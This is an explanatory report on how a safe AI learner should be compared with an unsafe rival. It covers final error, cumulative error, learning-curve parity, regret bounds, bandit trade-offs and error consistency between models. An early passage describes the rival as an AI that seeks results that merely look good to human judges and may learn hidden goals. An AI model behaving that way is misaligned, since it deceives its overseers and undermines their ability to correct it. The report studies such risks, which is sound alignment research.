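# Must a safe AI match an unsafe learner's final error rate or its whole learning curve?

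## The unsafe rival as a yardstick, and how learners are scored

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human interests. Many people in the field also want a safe system to be competitive, which means roughly as capable and as cheap as a system whose builders ignored safety. This comparison is fairly simple for systems with fixed abilities, but it is not obvious what "competitive" should mean for systems that learn. A learning system does badly at first and better later, and two such systems can reach the same level of skill by very different routes.

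### The unsafe rival

In March 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that he works by keeping one particular AI algorithm in mind, asking how it could cause trouble, and then looking for a safer variant. The algorithm may well be unsafe, but it serves as a benchmark because alignment researchers have to compete with it. He argued that the further a safe design falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to abandon safety and gamble on the alternative. This report calls such a benchmark the "unsafe rival", meaning the learning system that developers could build if they ignored safety.

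Christiano's example has three parts that developers train side by side: a policy that picks actions by searching through possible futures, roughly as the game-playing program AlphaZero does; a model that predicts what the system will observe next; and a reward function that imitates the scores humans give to sequences of actions and observations. He thinks a very powerful version would plausibly outcompete humans decisively. He also thinks it would be unsafe, because it would search for actions whose results look good to human judges, whether or not the results are good, and because its networks could learn goals that only coincide with high scores during training.

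Christiano wants a system that does nothing terrible and is nearly as good as the unsafe one. His *Desiderata for AI alignment* describes more fully what that would take. He remarks that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so he judges a method by how much it makes developers sacrifice. Ideally the safe system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. It would not need much more data or computation, or extra engineering for each new domain, and developers would not have to avoid particular techniques. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources spent on safety shrank towards zero as systems grew more powerful. He deliberately set a demanding standard, partly because developers would need global coordination to adopt an uncompetitive method.

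The condition about data concerns how a system learns as well as what it can do in the end. It does not specify how well the system must perform while it is still learning, and specifying that requires a way to score its performance.

### Errors and learning curves

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) introduces the standard set-up with a program that predicts each evening whether it will rain the next day. In round *t*, the learner receives a question *x*ₜ (here, a list of weather measurements), gives an answer *p*ₜ, and then finds out the correct answer *y*ₜ. Answers are 1 for rain and 0 for dry, so the loss |*p*ₜ − *y*ₜ| is 1 if the learner was wrong and 0 if it was right. An error is a round with a loss of 1.

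A predictor's error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. For a predictor that has stopped learning, this usually means the probability that it gets a new case wrong when cases are drawn from a fixed distribution *P*.

A learning curve plots the error rate against experience. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the formal definition. Take a training set *S*ₙ of *n* cases, let the learner *A* turn it into a predictor *A*(*S*ₙ), and find that predictor's error rate *R* on new cases. One training set may be unusually lucky or unlucky, so average over all the sets of that size that chance might have supplied:

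$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\, R(A(S_n))$$

The curve plots this quantity, which must be measured on new cases, against *n*. Hermann Ebbinghaus drew what are probably the earliest learning curves in 1885, but he counted how many repetitions a person needed to memorise lists of meaningless syllables, so his curves measure mastery of repeated material. Engineers who train neural networks often use "learning curve" for a plot of the error on the training data against the number of passes through it, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.

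Learning curves are often fitted well by a power law plus a constant, *an*⁻ᵇ + *c*, where *n* is the number of cases the learner has seen. The constant *c* is the final error rate, which remains however much data the learner gets, while *a* and *b* determine how quickly the learner approaches it. In an invented example, a fast and a slow learner both have *c* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.4, but *b* is 1 for the fast learner and ½ for the slow one. After 100 cases, the fast learner gets 5.4% of new cases wrong and the slow learner 9%. The slow learner needs 10,000 cases to reach 5.4%, though both error rates approach 5% as the data grows.

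Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula fits all real learning curves, and they collect examples in which more data makes a learner worse. Two learners' curves can also cross. One study they review compared logistic regression (a simple statistical model) with decision trees (a more flexible one) on 36 datasets, and the curves crossed on 15. On those 15, logistic regression was better with little data and the trees were better with a lot, so which learner is better depends on how much data there will be. People sometimes summarize a curve by the area under it, but this treats all amounts of data as equally likely and hides the crossing.

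### Training and deployment

How much the early part of a learning curve matters depends on who bears the errors. In batch learning, developers train a predictor on one set of cases, then stop and score it only on fresh ones. In online learning, every prediction counts toward the score, including the first. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in a 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) that the algorithm must make a prediction on each incoming case before it can use that case to improve.

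A self-driving system that trains in a simulator before it drives on roads fits the batch setting, because its simulated crashes waste computing time and do little other harm. If the system keeps learning from real traffic, the online setting fits better.

Today's AI agents can learn on the job, although they look at first like batch learners because their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are rarely updated after deployment. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents an external memory for lessons from past work. The agents attempted 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each, starting with an empty memory. They did about as well as agents without a memory on the first attempt, and better after that. Over all four attempts, the agents built on Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as those without a memory if they were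 told only whether each attempt had worked, and 2.6 times as often if they were also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

This is weaker evidence about learning curves because the four attempts repeated the same tasks, so the improvement partly resembles Ebbinghaus's memorization of syllables through repetition, and because the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The experiment does show that an agent's performance can improve while its weights stay fixed. Outside a simulation, an agent that learned this way would make its early errors on real customers.

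### Regret and the comparison class

A raw count of errors can be unfair to a learner, because some sequences are hard for anybody to predict. Orabona starts from a game in which a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 each round, and the player's loss is the squared distance between the two. If the hidden numbers are drawn at random from a distribution, even a player who knows that distribution will have an average loss per round equal to its variance σ², or σ²*T* over *T* rounds. It is reasonable to subtract this unavoidable loss before judging how well a player has done.

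Regret applies the same idea to sequences of any kind, random or not. It is the total performance that a learner loses over a run compared with a stated reference. The reference usually comes from a comparison class *C*, a set of predictors or policies chosen for the purpose. For yes-or-no predictions over *T* rounds:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(C) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - y_t| \;-\; \min_{h \in C} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |h(x_t) - y_t|$$

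The first sum is the number of errors the learner made. The second is the number made by the member *h* of the class that did best over the same rounds, picked with hindsight. The word "regret" has been in use since about 1951. Orabona notes that the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the idea, disliked the word because he found it too emotionally charged.

As an example, two learners predict the weather for five days and compete against a comparison class of just two predictors, one that always predicts "rain" and one that always predicts "dry". The copier predicts whatever the weather was the day before, and the counter predicts whichever weather has been more common so far. On the first day neither learner has any past weather to use, and both predict "dry".

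| Day | Weather | Always "rain" | Always "dry" | Copier | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | rain | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | dry | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | rain | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | rain | right | wrong | right | right |
| Errors | | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The best member of the class always says "rain" and makes one error. The copier's regret is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, and the counter's is 2 − 1 = 1. Both learners are right on day 5 and will say "rain" for day 6, so somebody who looked only at the end of the run would see no difference between them.

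These figures depend on the choice of class. If we add a predictor that reads a barometer and gets all five days right, the copier's regret rises to 3 and the counter's to 2, although their forecasts are the same. Regret can be negative if a learner beats every member of the class. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call regret low when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the gap between the learner's error rate and the best member's shrinks towards zero.

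The textbook reference is the best member of the comparison class, a fixed predictor chosen in hindsight that makes no early mistakes from learning. The unsafe rival is usually a different reference, because it has to learn too. If a safe learner and its rival face the same cases, the errors of the best fixed predictor cancel out, and the safe learner's extra errors equal its regret minus the rival's regret. If the copier were the safe learner and the counter its rival, the safe learner would make 2 − 1 = 1 extra error over the five days. So a safe learner can have large regret and still keep up with a rival that learns just as slowly.

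This arithmetic is valid only if both learners face the same cases. Two weather forecasters do, because their forecasts do not affect the weather. But how a system steers a car affects the situation it faces next, so two systems that steer differently will soon face different cases.

Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* uses comparison classes to define what it means for an AI to predict well. A class might contain every strategy a living human could carry out, or it might have only one member. Under a batch guarantee, a system with enough training will do almost as well on average as the best fixed predictor in the class, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Under an online guarantee, its total performance will come close to the best member's on any sequence of cases. Christiano prefers online guarantees because real-world data rarely follow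 the distribution a system trained on. This is a reason to distrust assumptions about data, but it has no direct bearing on whether a safe system must keep pace with an unsafe one while both are learning.

Such totals also count every error equally. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) uses "catastrophe" to mean a mistake so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In the online version of his scoring, a single catastrophe means the learner has failed, whatever else it did, but in the batch version a catastrophe during training carries no penalty.

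### Two trainee drivers

Suppose that Ana and Ben learn to drive at the same school, and a year after passing their tests they make the same small errors equally rarely. While learning, Ana clipped the kerb a dozen times in her first weeks and hardly ever after that. Ben clipped it only three times, but he drove into a parked van shortly before his test. A taxi firm hiring them now has no reason to prefer either, but the school, which paid to repair its cars, may well have a preference.

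Ana stands for the safe AI system and Ben for the unsafe rival. Is it enough that she ends up driving as well as he does, or must she also match him at every stage of the lessons, perhaps even having the same accidents?

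## Four standards, from equal final error to identical mistakes

Ana matches Ben if the school counts only the end result, but not if it counts every accident. The same ambiguity arises when we compare a safe AI system with an unsafe one, and there are at least four ways to resolve it.

### The definitions

Suppose a safe learner and an unsafe learner each make *T* decisions on the same sequence of cases, and their decisions do not affect later cases. Let *s*ₜ be the probability that the safe learner gets decision *t* wrong, and *u*ₜ the probability that the unsafe learner does. Each decision gives a learner one more case to learn from, so plotting these probabilities against *t* gives the two learning curves.

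Final error parity means that the safe learner's error rate is no higher than the rival's once both have finished learning:

$$s_T \le u_T$$

Cumulative parity means that the safe learner's expected number of errors over the whole run is no higher than the rival's, up to an allowance *A* that somebody has to state in advance and that may be zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t + A$$

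Curve parity means that the safe learner's error rate is no higher at any point of the run:

$$s_t \le u_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Same-mistakes matching is about individual cases. Let *S*ₜ be 1 if the safe learner actually gets decision *t* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and define *U*ₜ in the same way for the rival. Then the standard is

$$S_t = U_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Under the three parity standards, the safe learner must do no worse than the rival and may do better. Same-mistakes matching requires it to make the same mistakes as the rival, so a learner matching Ben would have to drive into the parked van, and a learner that never made a mistake would fail the standard.

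We can relax the requirement of identical mistakes to *S*ₜ ≤ *U*ₜ, so that the safe learner may err only where the unsafe learner also errs. This allows the safe learner to do better, but it is still very strict. A safe learner that made one mistake while the unsafe learner made a thousand would fail if the unsafe learner got that one case right.

Christiano's argument about competition supports a floor, because the pressure he describes comes from a safe design doing worse than the unsafe one. His argument gives no reason to object if the safe design does better. Copying is more useful to a scientist who wants to know whether two systems work the same way.

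### A million decisions

Same-mistakes matching implies curve parity, as long as it holds for whatever cases come up and not just on one run, because two learners that always err together are equally likely to err. Curve parity implies final error parity, since the curve includes the end of the run. It also implies cumulative parity with no allowance, since a learner that is no worse at any point cannot have a worse total. None of these implications works in reverse, and final error parity and cumulative parity do not imply each other.

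An invented example over 1,000,000 decisions shows why. The rival errs 10% of the time for the first 10,000 decisions and 1% of the time after that, so it makes 1,000 + 9,900 = 10,900 errors. (These are expected totals, and chance would typically move the actual count by about a hundred.) Four safe learners compete with it:

- Learner A errs 10% of the time for 100,000 decisions, then 1%.
- Learner B errs 1.09% of the time throughout.
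- Learner C has exactly the rival's curve but errs on different cases.
- Learner D errs 5% of the time for 5,000 decisions, 15% for the next 5,000, then 1%.

| Safe learner | Total errors | Final error rate | Final error parity | Cumulative parity, no allowance | Curve parity | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19,000 | 1% | yes | no | no | no |
| B | 10,900 | 1.09% | no | yes | no | no |
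| C | 10,900 | 1% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | 10,900 | 1% | yes | yes | no | no |

Learner D shows that a safe system can have both final error parity and cumulative parity without having curve parity. Its total errors and final error rate equal the rival's, but at decision 7,000 it errs 50% more often.

The standards can conflict, since A is better under final error parity and B is better under cumulative parity. If the system learns in a simulator and customers only use the finished version, A is the better product. If all million decisions affect customers and every error is equally harmful, B is better because it makes 8,100 fewer errors.

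How B compares with the rival also depends on when the run stops. After 10,000 decisions B has made 109 errors and the rival 1,000. B's lead then shrinks slowly until the two are level at exactly one million decisions, and after that B falls further and further behind. A needed ten times as many decisions as the rival to reach a 1% error rate, but it then errs at the same rate as the rival, so its deficit stays at 8,100 errors however long the run lasts. By ten million decisions A and B have made 109,000 errors each, and from then on A has made fewer than B.

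An allowance of 8,100 errors would let A pass cumulative parity. This allowance is less generous over a longer run, because it equals 74% of the rival's errors over one million decisions but 8% over ten million.

### Cheap exploration and good final choices

A and B are invented, but there is a theorem about a similar conflict. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among *K* options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compared two ways to score such a learner. Its cumulative regret *R*ₙ is how much reward it loses over *n* rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. Its simple regret *r*ₙ is how much it would lose, by the same comparison, on one further round using the arm it recommends after those *n* rounds. Cumulative regret corresponds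 to total errors here, and simple regret to final error.

They illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice harms a patient, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests formulas for a cream before selling one cares about the quality of the formula it finally picks.

The theorem is as follows. Suppose that, for any set of arms, a learner keeps its expected cumulative regret below some constant times *g*(*n*). Take three or more arms that each pay either 1 or 0, with probabilities that are all different and all below 1. Then for at least one way of ordering the arms,

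$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,g(n)}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and *D* is a constant that does not depend on *n*. The smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret must be. The slowest growth anyone can achieve for cumulative regret is logarithmic, and putting *g*(*n*) = ln *n* into the bound gives (Δ/2)*n*⁻ᴰ. Simple regret then falls no faster than a power of *n*. A learner that ignores cumulative regret and simply tries all the arms equally often does better in the long run, because its simple regret falls exponentially.

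This is because bad luck is hard to correct without more trials. Suppose the best arm gives no reward the first few times. To keep cumulative regret low, a learner has to treat it as a bad arm and try it only about ln *n* times in *n* rounds. An arm that gives a reward half the time has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of giving none in 10 trials, and a one in 10³⁰ chance of giving none in 100. So a learner that rarely goes back to the arm is much more likely to keep misjudging it. In the full proof, the worst arm has given no reward either, so the learner can't tell the two apart. The reordering deals with learners that favour the best arm by luck.

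A learner with low cumulative regret can still perform well at the end. If it recommends each arm with probability proportional to how often it chose that arm, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by *n*, which shrinks to zero whenever cumulative regret grows more slowly than *n*. The conflict is over how fast simple regret shrinks, and Bubeck and colleagues interpret their bound as a result about large *n*. In their simulations with 20 arms and moderate *n*, a standard method for keeping cumulative regret low made better final recommendations than testing every arm equally, because it soon concentrated on the promising arms.

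The theorem also doesn't prevent a safe learner from matching one particular rival on both scores, since the rival is subject to the same bound. But suppose there are two rivals, one whose developer lets it explore freely in a simulator and releases only the result, and another that learns from paying customers. Given the same large number of trials, no single safe learner can match both the first system's simple regret and the second's cumulative regret on every problem.

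The theorem also depends on the learner seeing only the result of its own choice. A weather predictor finds out whether it rained no matter what it predicted, so it never has to make a bad prediction to gather information, and the bound does not apply.

### Guarantees on the whole curve

Some guarantees restrict the shape of a learning curve as well as its total or final error. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) study learners that act in episodes, such as courses of treatment for successive patients. The shortfall in an episode is the best possible policy's expected result minus the learner's, and *N*(ε) is the number of episodes with a shortfall greater than ε.

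Regret adds up the shortfalls, so it does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. Dann and colleagues point out that a learner with the best possible regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment, as long as those patients become rare enough. The main alternative is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which fixes one value of ε and limits *N*(ε) with high probability. It does not limit shortfalls smaller than ε, so a learner can fall short by ε/2 in every episode forever. Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are within ε of the best policy.

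Uniform-PAC requires the limit to hold for every ε at once:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(N(\varepsilon) \le F(1/\varepsilon,\, \log(1/\delta)) \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and *F* is a polynomial that also depends on the size of the problem. If *F* were 100/ε², for example, the learner could have at most 10,000 episodes with a shortfall above 0.1 and at most 1,000,000 with a shortfall above 0.01. A suitable bound of this kind implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner converges to the best policy, meets the PAC guarantee at every ε, and has regret that grows roughly as √*T* over *T* episodes. Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves such a bound.

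The qualifier "with probability at least 1 − δ" is essential. They prove that no algorithm can satisfy a finite PAC bound for small ε and also keep its *expected* regret growing more slowly than *T* on every bandit problem. Under a finite bound, the learner will probably stop trying an arm that looks inferior. In rare runs that arm is actually the better one, and the learner then loses a little on every later round. Those losses grow in proportion to *T* and eventually dominate the average. A developer therefore needs a different learner for low average regret than for finitely many mistakes.

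Uniform-PAC is still weaker than a guarantee at every point on the curve, because it limits the number of bad episodes but not when they happen. Scattering learner A's 100,000 bad decisions over the whole million would change the shape of the curve but not the number of decisions at each error level. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that a Uniform-PAC learner could still choose a very bad policy in some late round. Their stronger guarantee limits the shortfall in every round *t*, and that limit can shrink no faster than about 1/√*t*. Algorithms that permanently discard options once they look bad enough can achieve this rate. "Optimistic" algorithms keep returning to neglected options in case those options are better than estimated, so they cannot achieve it, although at least one has a nearly optimal Uniform-PAC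 bound.

A falling ceiling on the safe learner's shortfall in every round is close to curve parity, but it compares the learner with the best possible policy rather than with the rival. To prove curve parity from such a ceiling, a developer would have to show that the rival's shortfall is never below that ceiling. Ceilings that hold for the worst possible problem are usually too loose for this.

### Error consistency

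Learner C and the rival have identical error rates, so no guarantee about rates can distinguish them. Counting how often they agree does not help much either. If C's errors are unrelated to the rival's, the two will both err on about 199 of a million cases (100 of the first 10,000 and 99 of the rest). Yet they will be both right or both wrong on nearly 98% of cases, because both are usually right.

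Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of cases on which they are both right or both wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

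If *c*_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, let two systems classify 1,000 pictures and get 100 wrong each. By chance, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the pictures. Suppose they both get the same 55 pictures wrong. Then each has 45 mistakes of its own, they agree on 910 pictures, and *κ* = (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Unrelated errors would give a *κ* of 0, and identical sets of errors would give a *κ* of 1.

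Error consistency (*κ*) measures how closely two systems' mistakes match, so it is the wrong score for a standard that only requires the safe system to do at least as well as its rival. If the safe system made only 50 mistakes, all on pictures that the rival also got wrong, it would do at least as well on every picture, but *κ* would be only 0.64. For learners that are still improving, *κ* also has to be calculated separately for each stage, because two unrelated beginners will share many early mistakes simply by making so many. If we pooled all million decisions, we would expect C and the rival to share 119 errors by chance, instead of 199.

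Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average *κ* of 0.33, while ResNet-50, a standard network, had a *κ* of only 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, had no higher a *κ* with people, but its *κ* with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks probably use very different strategies, which accuracy alone would not reveal. A high *κ* is weaker evidence that two systems use the same strategy, since they could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

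The measure is also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for published values. It finds that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the scores are too unstable to rank networks.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Measurements on language models give an idea of how closely systems' mistakes match when nobody is trying to make them match. They compare finished models, so they can show whether two models fail on the same cases, but not whether the models made those mistakes at the same stage of learning.

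In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on 200 harder questions. When two models are equally accurate, this correlation equals *κ*.

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes such figures easier to interpret. For two models that have the same error rate *p*, and whose errors have correlation ρ, it puts the share of cases that both get wrong at

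$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.46, both fail on 5.1% of cases, so they share about half their mistakes. If their errors were uncorrelated, they would share a tenth.

Models from the same family are only slightly more alike than models from different families. In Chen's tests, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between families on the easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder ones. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. In one version of this test, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between families. So even a developer's own models are far from copies of one another.

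Two models can fail on the same question and still give different wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate how often both models fail, given that at least one does, from how often their wrong answers agree when both fail. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this agreement on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

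In the example of the 1,000 pictures, at least one system was wrong on 145 and both were wrong on 55. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those 55, that would be 33 pictures, or 23% of the 145.

Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and therefore estimated chance agreement for each pair from the wrong answers of the other 36. After this correction, pairs that wrote structurally similar responses to unrelated open-ended prompts still tended to share more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the association was modest.

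In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and tempting options may explain much of this. But all 15 models in that study's voting test failed on only 1.6% of the questions. Chen found a larger share of shared failures in mathematics, where all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, about two and a half times as many as predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models. Some of these failures could reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would make every correct model look wrong in the same way.

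The figures are higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developers and model sizes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where they sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Their measure corrects for accuracy, as error consistency does, and also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. If the trend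 continues, safe and unsafe systems of equal ability may share more of their mistakes even if nobody requires it.

Near-copies already exist. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of one leaderboard's questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

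## What a bound on total error promises, and what it leaves open

Cumulative parity allows a safe learner a stated number of extra errors, and for some learners theorists can prove how large that number needs to be. Christiano relies on such bounds to argue that a safe system could keep up with an unsafe one. These bounds can hold for any sequence of cases, but they limit only the total number of errors, so a learner can satisfy one and still fail on the decisions people care about most.

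### Scoring the options not taken

According to *Online guarantees and AI control*, the size of the regret depends on whether a learner can find out how its other options would have done. A weather forecaster can, because once it rains, anybody can check what every predictor in the comparison class forecast that morning. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors.

Somebody guessing the code of a lock cannot do this, because each failed attempt rules out only one code. With a million codes, finding the right one takes about half a million attempts on average. Christiano says that regret in such cases is typically proportional to the size of the class. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, can resemble the lock. Many problems lie in between, because trying one option reveals something about others.

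Christiano also lets the comparison class include algorithms that learn from data, so it could include the unsafe learner. A bound on regret against that learner would then mean that the safe AI's total error exceeds the unsafe learner's by no more than the bound.

He calls these models crude and concedes that an online guarantee describes performance rather poorly, even for algorithms designed to meet one. But the models make no assumption about where the data come from, and they allow a more precise discussion than an informal idea of "predicting well" does.

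### The halving algorithm

A simple procedure called halving shows where the logarithm comes from. The learner starts with a finite set *H* of candidate rules for answering yes-or-no questions, one of which is always right. In each round, the learner predicts the majority answer among the rules that have fitted every answer so far. When the true answer arrives, it discards every rule that got the round wrong. Littlestone used this procedure to prove mistake bounds in 1988, as *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) notes.

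The proof, which *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) sets out, is short. If the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the surviving rules were wrong, so at most half of them remain. After *M* mistakes, at most |*H*|/2ᴹ rules remain. The learner never discards the rule that is always right, so at least one rule remains, and

$$1 \le \frac{|H|}{2^M}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad M \le \log_2 |H|$$

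With a million rules, log₂ |*H*| is 19.9, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the run lasts. Doubling the number of rules raises that limit by only one. A learner that followed one surviving rule until it failed could make 999,999 mistakes, because each mistake might eliminate only that rule.

The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. Suppose all million rules agree on every question for the first million rounds. The learner makes no mistakes in those rounds, but it also discards no rules, so it could still get the next 19 questions wrong.

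A straightforward version of halving has to list every surviving rule in every round, which is infeasible when the class is very large. Halving also requires that some rule in the class is never wrong, which is rarely true in real problems.

In *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, Hazan (2019) shows that when even the best of *N* experts makes *L* mistakes, a learner that does not randomise cannot guarantee fewer than 2*L*. The proof uses one expert who always says A, another who always says B, and an opponent who makes every one of the learner's predictions wrong. The learner errs in all *T* rounds, while the better expert errs in at most half of them.

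Randomising removes the factor of two. The learner gives every expert a weight, multiplies the weight by 1 − ε whenever the expert is wrong, and follows an expert picked at random in proportion to the weights. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$(1+\varepsilon)L + \frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon}$$

If there are a million experts and the best one makes 1,000 mistakes, setting ε to about 0.12 gives a bound of 1,235. So on average the learner makes at most about 235 more mistakes than the best expert, because it does not know in advance which expert to trust. Choosing the best ε requires knowing *L*, but Hazan notes that other methods achieve a similar bound without it.

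For learners that must try an option to find out how good it is, Christiano later separated two quantities that his earlier rule had combined. These are the number of policies in the comparison class, which still matters only through its logarithm, and the difficulty of exploration, which is at most the number of actions available in each round. With *K* actions and *N* policies, a learner can keep its regret over *T* rounds below 2√(*KT* ln *N*). For ten actions, a million policies and a million rounds, that is about 23,500, or 2.4% of the rounds. With a million actions instead of ten, the formula gives 7.4 million, which sets no limit because it is more than the number of rounds.

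A language model chooses among far more than a million possible replies. Christiano hopes demonstrations will solve the problem of finding a good one, since a learner that sees a good option in each round does not have to search by trial and error. He also expects that developers can check by experiment whether exploration is working.

### The low-stakes setting

Christiano's low-stakes setting extends the idea of a regret bound to agents whose decisions affect what they face next. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

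The formal version has a system that receives inputs *x*₁, …, *x*_T and produces outputs *y*₁, …, *y*_T. It uses three quantities:

- *U*ₜ(*y*) is the expected utility if somebody makes the system output *y* at step *t* and the system is aligned at every later step.
- ρ is an upper limit on *U*ₜ(*y*) − *U*ₜ(*y*′) for any two outputs *y* and *y*′. It is the most that a single decision can cost.
- *k* is the latency. Developers can train the system on everything up to step *t* before it has to make the decision at step *t* + *k*.

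The goal is a total utility within *O*(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned model would achieve, where *O* means "up to a constant factor".

Christiano's argument that this goal is attainable starts by supposing that developers can compute *U*ₜ exactly, and it takes *k* = 1 for simplicity. Let *M*ₜ be the model at step *t* and *y*ₜ its output. Let *M*ₜ\* be an aligned model that is competitive with *M*ₜ, and *y*ₜ\* the output it would give. Aligned decisions at every step would earn *U*₁(*y*₁\*). The real system earns *U*_T(*y*_T), because by step *T* it has made all its decisions itself. Between these two values, each step connects to the next:

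$$U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$$

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the real system outputs *y*ₜ and an aligned one takes over from step *t* + 1. When we add up the gaps at all the steps, the intermediate terms therefore cancel:

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

For example, suppose a purchasing system makes three decisions, and aligned decisions throughout would earn $100. Its first decision wastes $2, so even aligned decisions from then on would earn only $98. Its second is as good as the aligned one, and its third wastes $1. The system ends with $97, and its regret of $3 is the sum of the three gaps, 2 + 0 + 1.

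The cancellation removes an obstacle to comparing learners whose actions lead them into different situations. Each gap compares two outputs in the same situation, which is the one the real system reached. If a decision leads the system into trouble, the gap for that decision immediately includes all the harm that even perfect behaviour could no longer prevent.

Harm that depends on a combination of decisions can also be counted as a sum over individual decisions. If one wrong character ruins a program and the system cannot go back to correct it, the first wrong character destroys the program's whole value and later ones add no harm. But ρ must then be at least as large as that value, and if nobody can ever repair a mistake, ρ may be so large that the bound is useless.

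The remaining problem is online learning with losses *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ\*) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ). Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model a little in the direction that reduces its loss on recent examples. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck) and the reference model is fixed, the regret of gradient descent is *O*(ρ√*T*).

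Suppose a decision costs at most $10, retraining lags 100 decisions behind, and the hidden constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the goal allows a loss of 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision, while the worst possible loss is $10 million. Over 100 million decisions, the goal allows a loss of $10 million, or 10 cents per decision.

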